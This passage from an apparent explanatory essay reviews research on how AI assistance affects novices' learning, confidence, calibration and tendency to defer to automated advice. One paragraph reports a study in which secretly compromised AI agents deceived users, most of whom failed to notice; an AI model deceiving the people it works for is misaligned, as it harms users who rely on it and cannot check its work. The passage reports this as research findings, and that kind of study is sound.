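| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who used AI to deal with their errors had the lowest scores. This is consistent with people learning to notice errors by resolving them, but the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the weakest programmers may have just needed the most help. Most participants also had several years of programming experience and were new only to Trio, and the exercise took about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require even less from the user than a chatbot does.

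Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. After each practice session, students took an exam without AI or books. Those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and didn't notice that they had learned less. Students who had practised with an AI tutor that gave hints did about as well as those without AI.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was students using the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Its errors may also have taught them bad mathematics, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems.

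A later study, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), supports that reading because its AI had the correct answers. The study included three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, participants practised fractions with or without GPT-5, then did three more problems without it. The AI group solved 71% of these and the control group solved 77%. An earlier experiment had found a larger gap, but its exclusion rules may have left weaker participants in the AI group.

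In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Those participants later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score.

These exams measure competence without AI, and judgment only indirectly. A student who can't solve a problem will probably struggle to recognise a wrong solution, but the experiments didn't measure this. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had used AI for answers skipped more problems afterwards. This is bad for learning fractions, but in a dangerous job, giving up sooner when the AI is unavailable could be safer.

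AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test without AI, from a baseline of 56.3%. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. AI users spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and many asked the chatbot to explain concepts.

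If the same is true of safety information, AI could improve people's ability to foresee hazards, since much of that depends on knowing facts. It is less clear that reading explanations would help someone recognise a faulty connection. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved greatly. An AI that gives feedback on a person's own attempts might train judgment in the same way.

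*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study that comes closer to testing whether people notice errors, because participants judged whether claims were true. The 2026 paper reports that AI improved their accuracy while they had it, but their accuracy before receiving help didn't detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over the weeks.

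Studies of ordinary use cover far more people but give weaker evidence about cause. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. According to Fan, after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their scores on supervised tests of retention fell while unsupervised scores rose. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a change in practice style between cohorts of competitive programmers that is consistent with AI use, but its tests do not establish that AI caused it. Fan concludes that the existing evidence does not show whether AI raises or lowers skills across the whole population.

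The second premise is about the gap between what people produce and what they understand, so it doesn't depend on that claim. To test it directly, researchers could compare novices who use AI with people who produce work of the same standard without it. Both groups would then look, without AI, for hazards, planted errors and reasons to stop. If the novices did equally well, the premise would be false for that task. None of the trials above made this comparison or measured foresight of hazards or the decision to stop a dangerous job.

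There is some evidence that finished work becomes a less reliable sign of skill when people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles and gave some of the participants help from a simulated AI that was always correct. When the researchers used performance in the middle phase to predict later unaided performance, they overestimated the people who had used AI and underestimated those who hadn't. An employer who judges a new worker by AI-assisted output could also overestimate what the worker can do unaided.

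### An AI that supplies the judgment

Novices who learn nothing from using AI might still be safe if the AI were good enough. A residual-current device, a safety switch found in many modern homes, cuts the power when current leaks to earth, and it protects people who have never heard of leakage current. An AI could protect people from many more hazards in a similar way. For electrical work, it could ask about the fuse box before giving instructions, warn the user about the live wire, check a photograph of the finished work and insist on an electrician when the job requires one. In software, it could find and fix flaws without involving the user.

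The AI would only have to supply more judgment than the novice would otherwise have gained from experience, and amateurs who have done only a few repairs don't have much. Leading models have been trained on a great deal of writing about accidents, including rare ones that most amateurs will never see. If the person and the AI together catch more dangers than an experienced amateur does alone, the novice's lack of judgment is not a concern, just as drivers don't need to know how airbags work to be protected by them.

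The trials give this view some support. The programmers with AI made fewer errors in the first place, and the doctors in Wu and colleagues' study of medical consultations wrote better treatment plans with AI. Models have also improved since the early trials, so GPT-4's poor record on school mathematics in 2023 is weak evidence about a current model. But better models may not restore the learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between model versions in their effects on learning. If progress in AI defeats the argument, it will probably do so by making the third premise false.

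The other half of Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when an AI lacks the necessary judgment. They gave 373 consultants a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4. The case's spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but its interview notes held details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand to invest in. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and among those also trained to use it, only 60% did.

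AI users' recommendations were also more persuasive, even when they were wrong, which would make the errors harder for a manager to catch. The participants were professionals doing familiar work, so experience did not fully protect them. A current model might well solve this case, so the experiment is best treated as a historical result. It still shows that people can do worse with an AI than without it when they can't tell what its limits are.

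Missing information is harder to fix with a better model. The consultants had the interview notes, but a novice at home may never mention the decisive fact. Only the novice can smell the burning or remember that a previous owner rewired the kitchen, and they may not realise that either is relevant. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of AI in medical training, reports that models may be vulnerable to incorrect or insufficient input.

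An AI can ask the user questions, but answering some of them takes judgment. A person who says a wire is dead may have tested it properly or may only have flipped the switch. Cameras and sensors would help the AI check. The problem is smaller in software, where an AI agent can read all the code and run tests itself, but even there the user may be the only one who knows that the "test data" are real patients' records.

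An AI also needs to recognise what it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions. A model that fails to answer correctly may give a wrong answer, give a partial answer or admit that it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of these failures that are wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

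The models that know the most are not always the safest for someone who can't check the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so we can work out how often each model is wrong. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers about 68 correctly and 22 wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59 correctly and 5 wrongly. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is therefore about 69% (22 of 32). An expert might prefer Fable 5.1 and discard its errors, but a novice who believes every answer would accept more than four times as many wrong ones from it as from Gemini 4 Carbon.

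A low guessing rate alone isn't enough, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking. The test also measures recall of facts, so it doesn't show how often a model would overlook a hazard in a conversation about wiring.

Progress has nevertheless been quick. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models' net scores were barely above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, even after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The wide differences between current models suggest that the third premise may hold for users of one chatbot but not another.

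To refute the argument for a given task, researchers would have to show that novices with AI miss no more dangerous errors than people who can do the same work without AI. The test should include hazards that only the user can observe, since an AI would find the others more easily. The refutation would stand even if the novices had learned nothing, but only while the AI was available and at least as good as the one tested.

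### From missing judgment to hidden dangers

The conclusion is ambiguous even if all three premises are true, because "more of what they produce" could mean a larger share or a larger number. Suppose 100 people try to build a booking website without AI. Ten succeed, and four of their sites expose customers' data. With AI, 80 succeed and eight sites expose data. The share of sites that expose data falls from 40% to 10%, but the number doubles from four to eight.

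In this invented example, lack of competence had protected the public, because the 90 people who failed to build a website had no customers whose data they could lose. AI removes that protection, and the combined judgment of the users and the AI must replace it. If the AI were good enough that only one of the 80 sites exposed data, the number of dangerous sites would fall as well.

Failing to finish a task keeps people safe in only some kinds of work. A half-built website is usually harmless, while a half-finished electrical repair can leave bare wires in the wall. In work like electrical repair, AI could reduce accidents just by helping people finish properly.

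Researchers could test the conclusion by having inspectors examine the finished and unfinished work of novices with and without AI, without knowing who used it. The inspectors would count the dangers that the novices had failed to report. If the group with AI left no more of these in total than the group without it, the conclusion would be false for that task, regardless of how AI had affected the novices' judgment.

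## Confidence and the decision to act

A novice who doesn't recognize a danger may still avoid it because they feel unsure. For example, someone who doubts that a wire is dead can stop and call an electrician without knowing what is wrong. AI could weaken this safeguard by making people more confident than they should be, or strengthen it by giving them good reasons to doubt.

### Measuring confidence

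Overestimation is the score people think they got minus their actual score. A person who believes they answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, but got 13 right, overestimates by four.

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, gives the example of a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence in a set of judgments and is right about 70% of the time. The simplest measure of calibration is a subtraction:

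$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean stated confidence} - \text{share of answers that are right}$$

Someone who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a person answers ten questions with 90% confidence and ten with 50%, and gets seven right in each set. Their mean confidence and their accuracy are both 70%, so their measured overconfidence is zero, although they were too sure of one set and not sure enough of the other. Researchers therefore also plot accuracy at each level of confidence, which gives a calibration curve. Perfect calibration is a diagonal line on this graph.

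Discrimination is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A person who is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so their confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

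### The action threshold

Confidence matters for accidents because people tend to act once they feel sure enough. How sure they should be depends on what is at stake. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting correctly, $L$ the loss from acting on a mistake, and $c$ the chance of being right. Acting is better than doing nothing when $cB > (1-c)L$, which rearranges to:

$$c > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

If a mistake would be nine times as bad as a success would be good, a person needs to be at least 90% confident of success for acting to be worthwhile. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. Few people do this calculation, but most want to be surer before rewiring a socket than before painting a wall.

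Overconfident people take more risk than they intend, even if they act only when they feel sure enough. Someone who waits until they feel 90% sure, but is right only 60% of the time when they feel that way, accepts a 40% chance of a mistake while believing it is 10%. Someone who feels 100% sure will go ahead no matter how bad a mistake would be, because they think it cannot happen.

Confidence can affect several decisions in one job. A person who feels sure enough to start a repair adds to the number of attempts, and confidence may also lead people to try activities they would never otherwise have tried. Someone who then skips the final test because they feel sure of their work raises the chance that nobody catches an error in time.

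The number of mistaken actions is:

$$M = n \times s \times (1 - q)$$

Here $n$ is the number of decisions people face, $s$ is the share in which their confidence passes the threshold, and $q$ is how often they are right in those cases. AI can reduce $M$ by raising $q$ and increase it by raising $s$. We can infer something about $q$ from better calibration, but nothing about $s$.

Too little confidence can also do harm. A parent who correctly suspects that a child needs a hospital, but isn't sure enough to go, may wait too long. An AI that made this parent more confident would prevent harm.

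### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

The best-known experiments on confidence and AI are in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 246 adults in the United States to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared next to a ChatGPT window, which participants had to use at least once per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they guessed how many they had got right.

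On average, participants using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems but guessed they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study by other researchers, 3,543 people solved an average of 9.5 of the same problems without AI. ChatGPT therefore seems to have raised scores by about 3.5 problems, but the people using it overestimated their scores by about the same amount.

Participants may not have guessed carefully, and the comparison group came from another study. A follow-up experiment with 452 participants addressed both problems. The researchers promised everyone a bonus for an accurate guess and included a comparison group without AI.

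| Average result in the follow-up | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own guess | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimation | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers, out of 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, out of 100 | 83 | 73 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Both groups still overestimated their performance despite the bonus, and people without AI did so just as much as people with it. The follow-up therefore does not support the many accounts of the study that blame the overestimation on AI, including Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

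If we subtract accuracy from confidence, the AI users were less overconfident. Their average confidence was about 85 and they were right 67% of the time, a gap of 18 points. Those without AI averaged about 75 and were right 49% of the time, a gap of 27 points. This comparison is rough because the confidence slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", which is not quite a percentage scale.

More worryingly, AI users were ten points more confident in their wrong answers than the other group was in theirs. If people acted only on answers they rated above 80, the average wrong answer would pass the threshold only in the ChatGPT group. But AI users had fewer wrong answers to act on, 6.7 instead of 10.3. They would make more mistaken decisions overall only if ChatGPT made a wrong answer at least 1.54 times as likely to pass the threshold, and we can't determine from the averages whether it did.

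Neither group was good at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AUC of 0.62 means that, given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a person would be more confident in the right one only 62% of the time. They would therefore find it hard to choose which answers to take to an expert.

People who said they knew more about the technical side of AI judged their scores less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the correlation was only about 0.2, and participants rated their own knowledge, so people who overrate their test scores may also overrate what they know about AI.

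Participants used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, now an old model, which solved 68% of the problems on its own. A current model would probably solve nearly all of them, and people who still guessed 17 out of 20 would be underestimating themselves. The exact gap of four questions is therefore unlikely to carry over to today's models. Participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may last longer, because a better model's answers are not necessarily easier for a novice to judge. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, also points out that participants had to use ChatGPT, and that coding or creative writing might give different results.

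### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Psychologists have long reported that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect after David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who described it in 1999. According to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), the bottom quarter of their participants placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Dunning and Kruger's explanation was that people need the same skills to do a task well and to recognise when they have done it badly. If so, novices would be especially prone to accidents, because the people with the least ability would also feel the least need to stop.

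Critics argue that the Dunning-Kruger pattern is at least partly a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses that they got 13 out of 20, regardless of skill. Those who scored 7 overestimate by 6, and those who scored 17 underestimate by 4. A graph of these results would look like a Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the strong participants have no more insight into their own scores than the weak ones.

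Luck also makes low scorers look more overconfident than they are. A test score depends partly on lucky and unlucky guesses, so the lowest scorers include some people who were unlucky that day. Their estimates of their own scores reflect their usual ability, which is higher than their score, so they appear to overestimate themselves. The reverse happens among the highest scorers. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

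To separate a real effect from these artefacts, Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model with a hidden skill level $\theta$ for each person:

$$\text{share right} = \Phi(\theta), \qquad \text{share they think is right} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias $b$ raises or lowers everyone's guess, and a larger noise $\sigma$ means that guesses follow skill less closely. If $\sigma$ is above 1, people of different skill make more similar guesses, so the weakest overestimate more than the strongest. The researchers count a result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if $b$ is above 0 and $\sigma$ is above 1.

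In the follow-up, they estimated $\sigma$ at 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.36 for the AI group. They concluded that the effect had disappeared among AI users because this interval includes 1. But it also includes values that would mean a milder effect, so it would be safer to say that the effect shrank and may have disappeared.

The change looks small when measured in test scores. Using the follow-up's estimates in the formula, a person without AI who solves 10 problems guesses about 13.8, and one who solves 16 guesses about 17.0. With AI, the guesses are about 14.2 and 18.1. Without AI, the weaker person overestimates by 2.7 problems more than the stronger one, and with AI by 2.2 more. The difference that remains with AI comes mostly from the test's upper limit, since someone who solves 16 problems can't overestimate by more than four.

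Overestimation was also uneven in the raw scores. In the original experiment, the lowest-scoring AI users overestimated their scores by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring by 1.7, although Dolan writes that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts.

ChatGPT also made the participants' scores more alike, which makes any link between skill and confidence harder to detect. All 22 people in the top group of the original experiment scored 16. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did. A reviewer assessing accident risk therefore could not assume that only the weakest users are overconfident.

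### Biology novices with and without AI

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study led by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used much harder questions. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people without science backgrounds took written tests on subjects such as virology and laboratory methods, alternating between working with AI and with the internet only. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI.

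Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest task. The AI users had several leading models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could compare the models' answers. Every 30 minutes, participants wrote down their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100.

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. AI users were also more confident at every point in the work. Both groups were badly overconfident, but the AI group was better calibrated. Above 40% confidence, AI users were right more often than controls who reported the same confidence. At 100% reported confidence, AI users were right about 45% of the time and controls about 35%.

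This is progress, but a 55% error rate among answers that people feel certain about would be alarming in any dangerous job. The percentages are also approximate because only ten people supplied the answers to the written tests, so a few people's habits could have affected the results.

AI may have improved calibration just by making more of the confident answers correct, without teaching anyone to judge their own answers. With accuracy at 5%, almost any confidence is too high. Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, could even have increased while the calibration curve improved. AI raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, so this would happen if average confidence rose by more than that.

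### Better calibrated, with more mistakes

How often people act on these answers depends on how often they feel certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that controls are fully confident on 10 of 100 questions and AI users on 30, and that people act only on those answers. The study's chart of confidence ratings supports the direction of this difference, since AI users' ratings bunched between 90 and 100 while controls' were more spread out.

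| Out of 100 questions | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with full confidence (invented) | 10 | 30 |
| Share of those that are right (from the study) | 35% | 45% |
| Correct actions | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistaken actions | 6.5 | 16.5 |

Mistaken actions rise from 6.5 to 16.5, about 2.5 times as many, even though the AI users are better calibrated. This happens because they take three times as many actions, and each one is only slightly less likely to be mistaken.

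The result depends on the invented shares. AI users would make the same number of mistakes as controls if they were fully confident on about 12 questions, and fewer if they were confident on only 11. With an error rate of 55%, confidence can grow only slightly before mistakes increase.

In this example, AI adds ten correct actions as well as ten mistakes. Whether its users are better off overall therefore depends on whether a typical mistake does more harm than a typical success does good. That isn't the case for guesses in a pub quiz, but it almost certainly is for an unfamiliar procedure with a dangerous microbe. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* briefly mentions this kind of risk in its discussion, which covers harm from "well-intentioned but insufficiently cautious individuals" as well as from malicious ones.

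A more accurate AI could reverse the result. If AI users were still certain on 30 questions but right on 80% of those, they would make six mistakes, slightly fewer than the controls, and 24 correct decisions. At 95%, they would make 1.5 mistakes. Since current models are much stronger than those in the study, the result has probably already reversed for some tasks. The risk is greatest where the AI is good enough to make people certain but still too inaccurate to justify their certainty.

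### How AI changes people's confidence

Some of the confidence people gain from AI comes from how an answer looks. Koch describes an experiment with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

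In another experiment that Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect continued after the AI was no longer involved. A novice could therefore become surer of one wiring job because a chatbot sounded sure about a different one.

People who start out unsure seem most open to this influence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models changed people's minds 89% of the time in an experiment where participants began with low confidence, and 44% of the time in one with high initial confidence. In a further experiment, even a model designed to be unhelpful persuaded unsure participants 61% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also finds that confident people were less likely to accept an AI's answer when it conflicted with their own, with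 each extra point of confidence lowering the odds of acceptance by about 42%.

This could be bad for safety. Unsure novices are the people most likely to have stopped or called an expert, and AI can make them confident enough to go ahead. Overconfident novices have the most to gain from a correction, but they are less likely to accept one. Still, confident people changed their minds 44% of the time, which is a considerable effect and would prevent accidents when the AI was right and the person was wrong.

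The design of the AI can also lower users' confidence in their own answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing users where an AI's answer was uncertain. Participants rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.28 out of 5 without any such display, and at 4.09 with a display that marked uncertain links in the AI's reasoning. With that display, their confidence in the AI's answers rose from 3.24 to 3.52. The 0.19-point drop is small, and it would prevent accidents only if people became less sure of their wrong answers.

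### Confidence without competence

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested how different chatbots affect people's sense of understanding. The 85 participants, mostly university students, used AI to learn an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot or one of three versions that made them do more of the thinking. One asked users to explain the answer in their own words, another presented counterarguments, and the third gave hints before solutions.

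Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but scored only 1.90 out of 3 on a test of it and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Those who had to explain the concept themselves rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and scored higher on the test, at 2.36, though that difference in scores could be due to chance. The hints produced the clearest improvement, a large and statistically significant increase in puzzle scores.

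All four groups used AI, although the paper at one point describes the ordinary chatbot group as learning without AI support. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI makes people more overconfident than working alone. It does suggest that a chatbot which makes users test their understanding can bring their confidence closer to their competence. A safety feature could do the same by asking users to explain how they know that the power is off.

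Koch offers a broader theory, "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling". Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and decoupling means that things which normally change together stop doing so. Koch's theory has four parts:

- the quality of what people produce
- their underlying understanding
- their assessment of their own ability
- their calibration

AI can improve people's work much faster than their understanding, as in the programming and mathematics trials. Koch predicts that people will judge their ability by the improved work, and that their calibration will therefore stagnate or get worse. Koch allows for exceptions where people have other evidence of their competence, such as expertise or outside feedback.

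Calibration improved among the biology novices, which conflicts with this prediction. The follow-up by Fernandes and colleagues also conflicts with it, because overestimation was the same with and without AI. Their original experiment fits the theory better, since the estimated bias was about twice as high as in the earlier study without AI. But that comparison used people from two separate studies, and the difference did not appear when the researchers recruited both groups together.

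The evidence is also mixed on discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that relying on external tools can inflate people's sense of what they know and weaken this ability. In the follow-up with the law-school problems, however, discrimination was almost identical with and without AI.

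Part of the disagreement may come from measuring confidence in different things. The biology novices rated answers they had produced with AI. Koch is also concerned with whether people misjudge their own competence, which matters when the AI is unavailable or when they have to notice something it can't detect. Someone could be well calibrated about an AI-assisted wiring plan and still greatly overrate their ability to spot a loose connection.

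The original law-school experiment includes a small test of whether using AI makes people more confident in their unaided ability. Before starting, participants estimated that they would solve 11.64 of the 20 problems without AI. After working through all 20 with ChatGPT, they estimated 11.61, even though they believed that AI had helped them a lot. But the session lasted about 42 minutes, and months of successful AI-assisted work could have a different effect.

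## Checking the AI's work

People who doubt an AI's answer may check it. Good checking lowers $m$, the chance in the harm formula that nobody catches a dangerous error in time. AI could raise $m$ because people tend to watch a system less closely when it usually works, and they sometimes accept its advice even when they have better evidence. Psychologists studied both tendencies in aviation long before chatbots were common.

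### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. A programmer who reads all of a coding agent's changes on Monday but approves them unread by Friday has become complacent, even if every change is fine. Automation bias is the mistake of following a system's advice, or missing a problem it fails to flag, despite evidence that the system is wrong.

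Those mistakes are of two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a chatbot might fail to mention a scorch mark in a photograph of a fuse box, and the user might then overlook a mark they would have spotted alone. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite signs that it is wrong. For example, a user might trust a chatbot's statement that a wire is dead and touch it, even though the voltage tester lights up. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, because the user has no advice to question.

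*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both tendencies. It finds that complacency occurs when people do several things at once and the manual work competes with monitoring the automation for their attention. A novice who is holding a screwdriver, reading instructions and typing questions is in a similar position.

### A simulated flight

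*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, which happened 100 times over eight short flights.

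Half of the students had a computerised aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It was right 88 times, gave no prompt six times and gave a wrong prompt six times. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could have caught every failure by glancing at the right part of the screen.

On the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed 41% and students without it missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students with the aid also followed about 65% of the wrong prompts. Blind faith doesn't explain this well, because they underrated the aid. On average, they estimated that it announced events 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, according to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA.

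The abstract of the 1999 paper describes the unaided group as outperforming the aided one. That is true of the events the aid missed, but the averages in the NASA report give a different result for the whole experiment:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
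| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the third row follows from the unaided group's total. Those students received no prompts, so they couldn't follow a wrong one. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted any response to the six unprompted events, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing them.

The aid prevented about 11 errors per person and caused about six. On a real flight, it would still have increased the total harm if the errors it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the errors it prevented.

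Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, and neither did ordering people to verify every prompt or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unprompted events. The small print under many chatbots that asks users to check important answers closely resembles one of the remedies that failed, so it may not help either.

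### Experts make these errors too

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so the students' inexperience in a cockpit may not fully explain their errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

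Experience does seem to help with some tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong, although doctors might learn to distrust a real product that failed as often as 12 times in 40.

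*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found no sign that expertise protected people who used AI agents. In the study, 303 people did tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Beforehand, 75.9% said they often checked AI output, but in the basic condition only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. The figure was 6.8% for participants with advanced computing expertise and 9.6% for the rest, too small a difference to conclude that expertise made people worse at noticing. The agents' deceptions were deliberate, and people may notice ordinary mistakes more often.

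Noticing errors is one part of judgment, and experts normally have more of the knowledge needed to notice them. That knowledge helps little if they don't check the AI's work, or if they trust the AI over what they see.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors would catch a chatbot's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports on the trial's 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

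NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult the AI. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These scores cover all six cases, but only three had flawed advice, so the loss in those three was probably larger. It was about 28 points if the errors didn't lower scores in the other three.

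The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier study with a different kind of AI did include that baseline. Clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time on their own, McKnight's Senior Living reports. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, the gain from the standard model would be cancelled out if clinicians used the biased one in about one case in five.

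People defer to an AI more when its answers are harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. This puts novices at a disadvantage, because they find most checks hard. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Forming an opinion before asking the AI may therefore help, but complete novices often can't form one.

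### Joint Activity Testing

The Pakistani trial used one fixed mixture of good and bad advice. Joint Activity Testing measures how people perform as the quality of the AI varies. People and the AI work together on a range of difficult cases, and researchers report results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately well and badly. Its developers argue in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that a single average can hide rare but severe failures.

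In their largest reported test, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, with and without an early-warning algorithm, which was not a language model. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergency patients from the others. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the algorithm's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A 100% loss means participants were no more worried about emergency patients than about the others, and a larger loss means they were more worried about the others.

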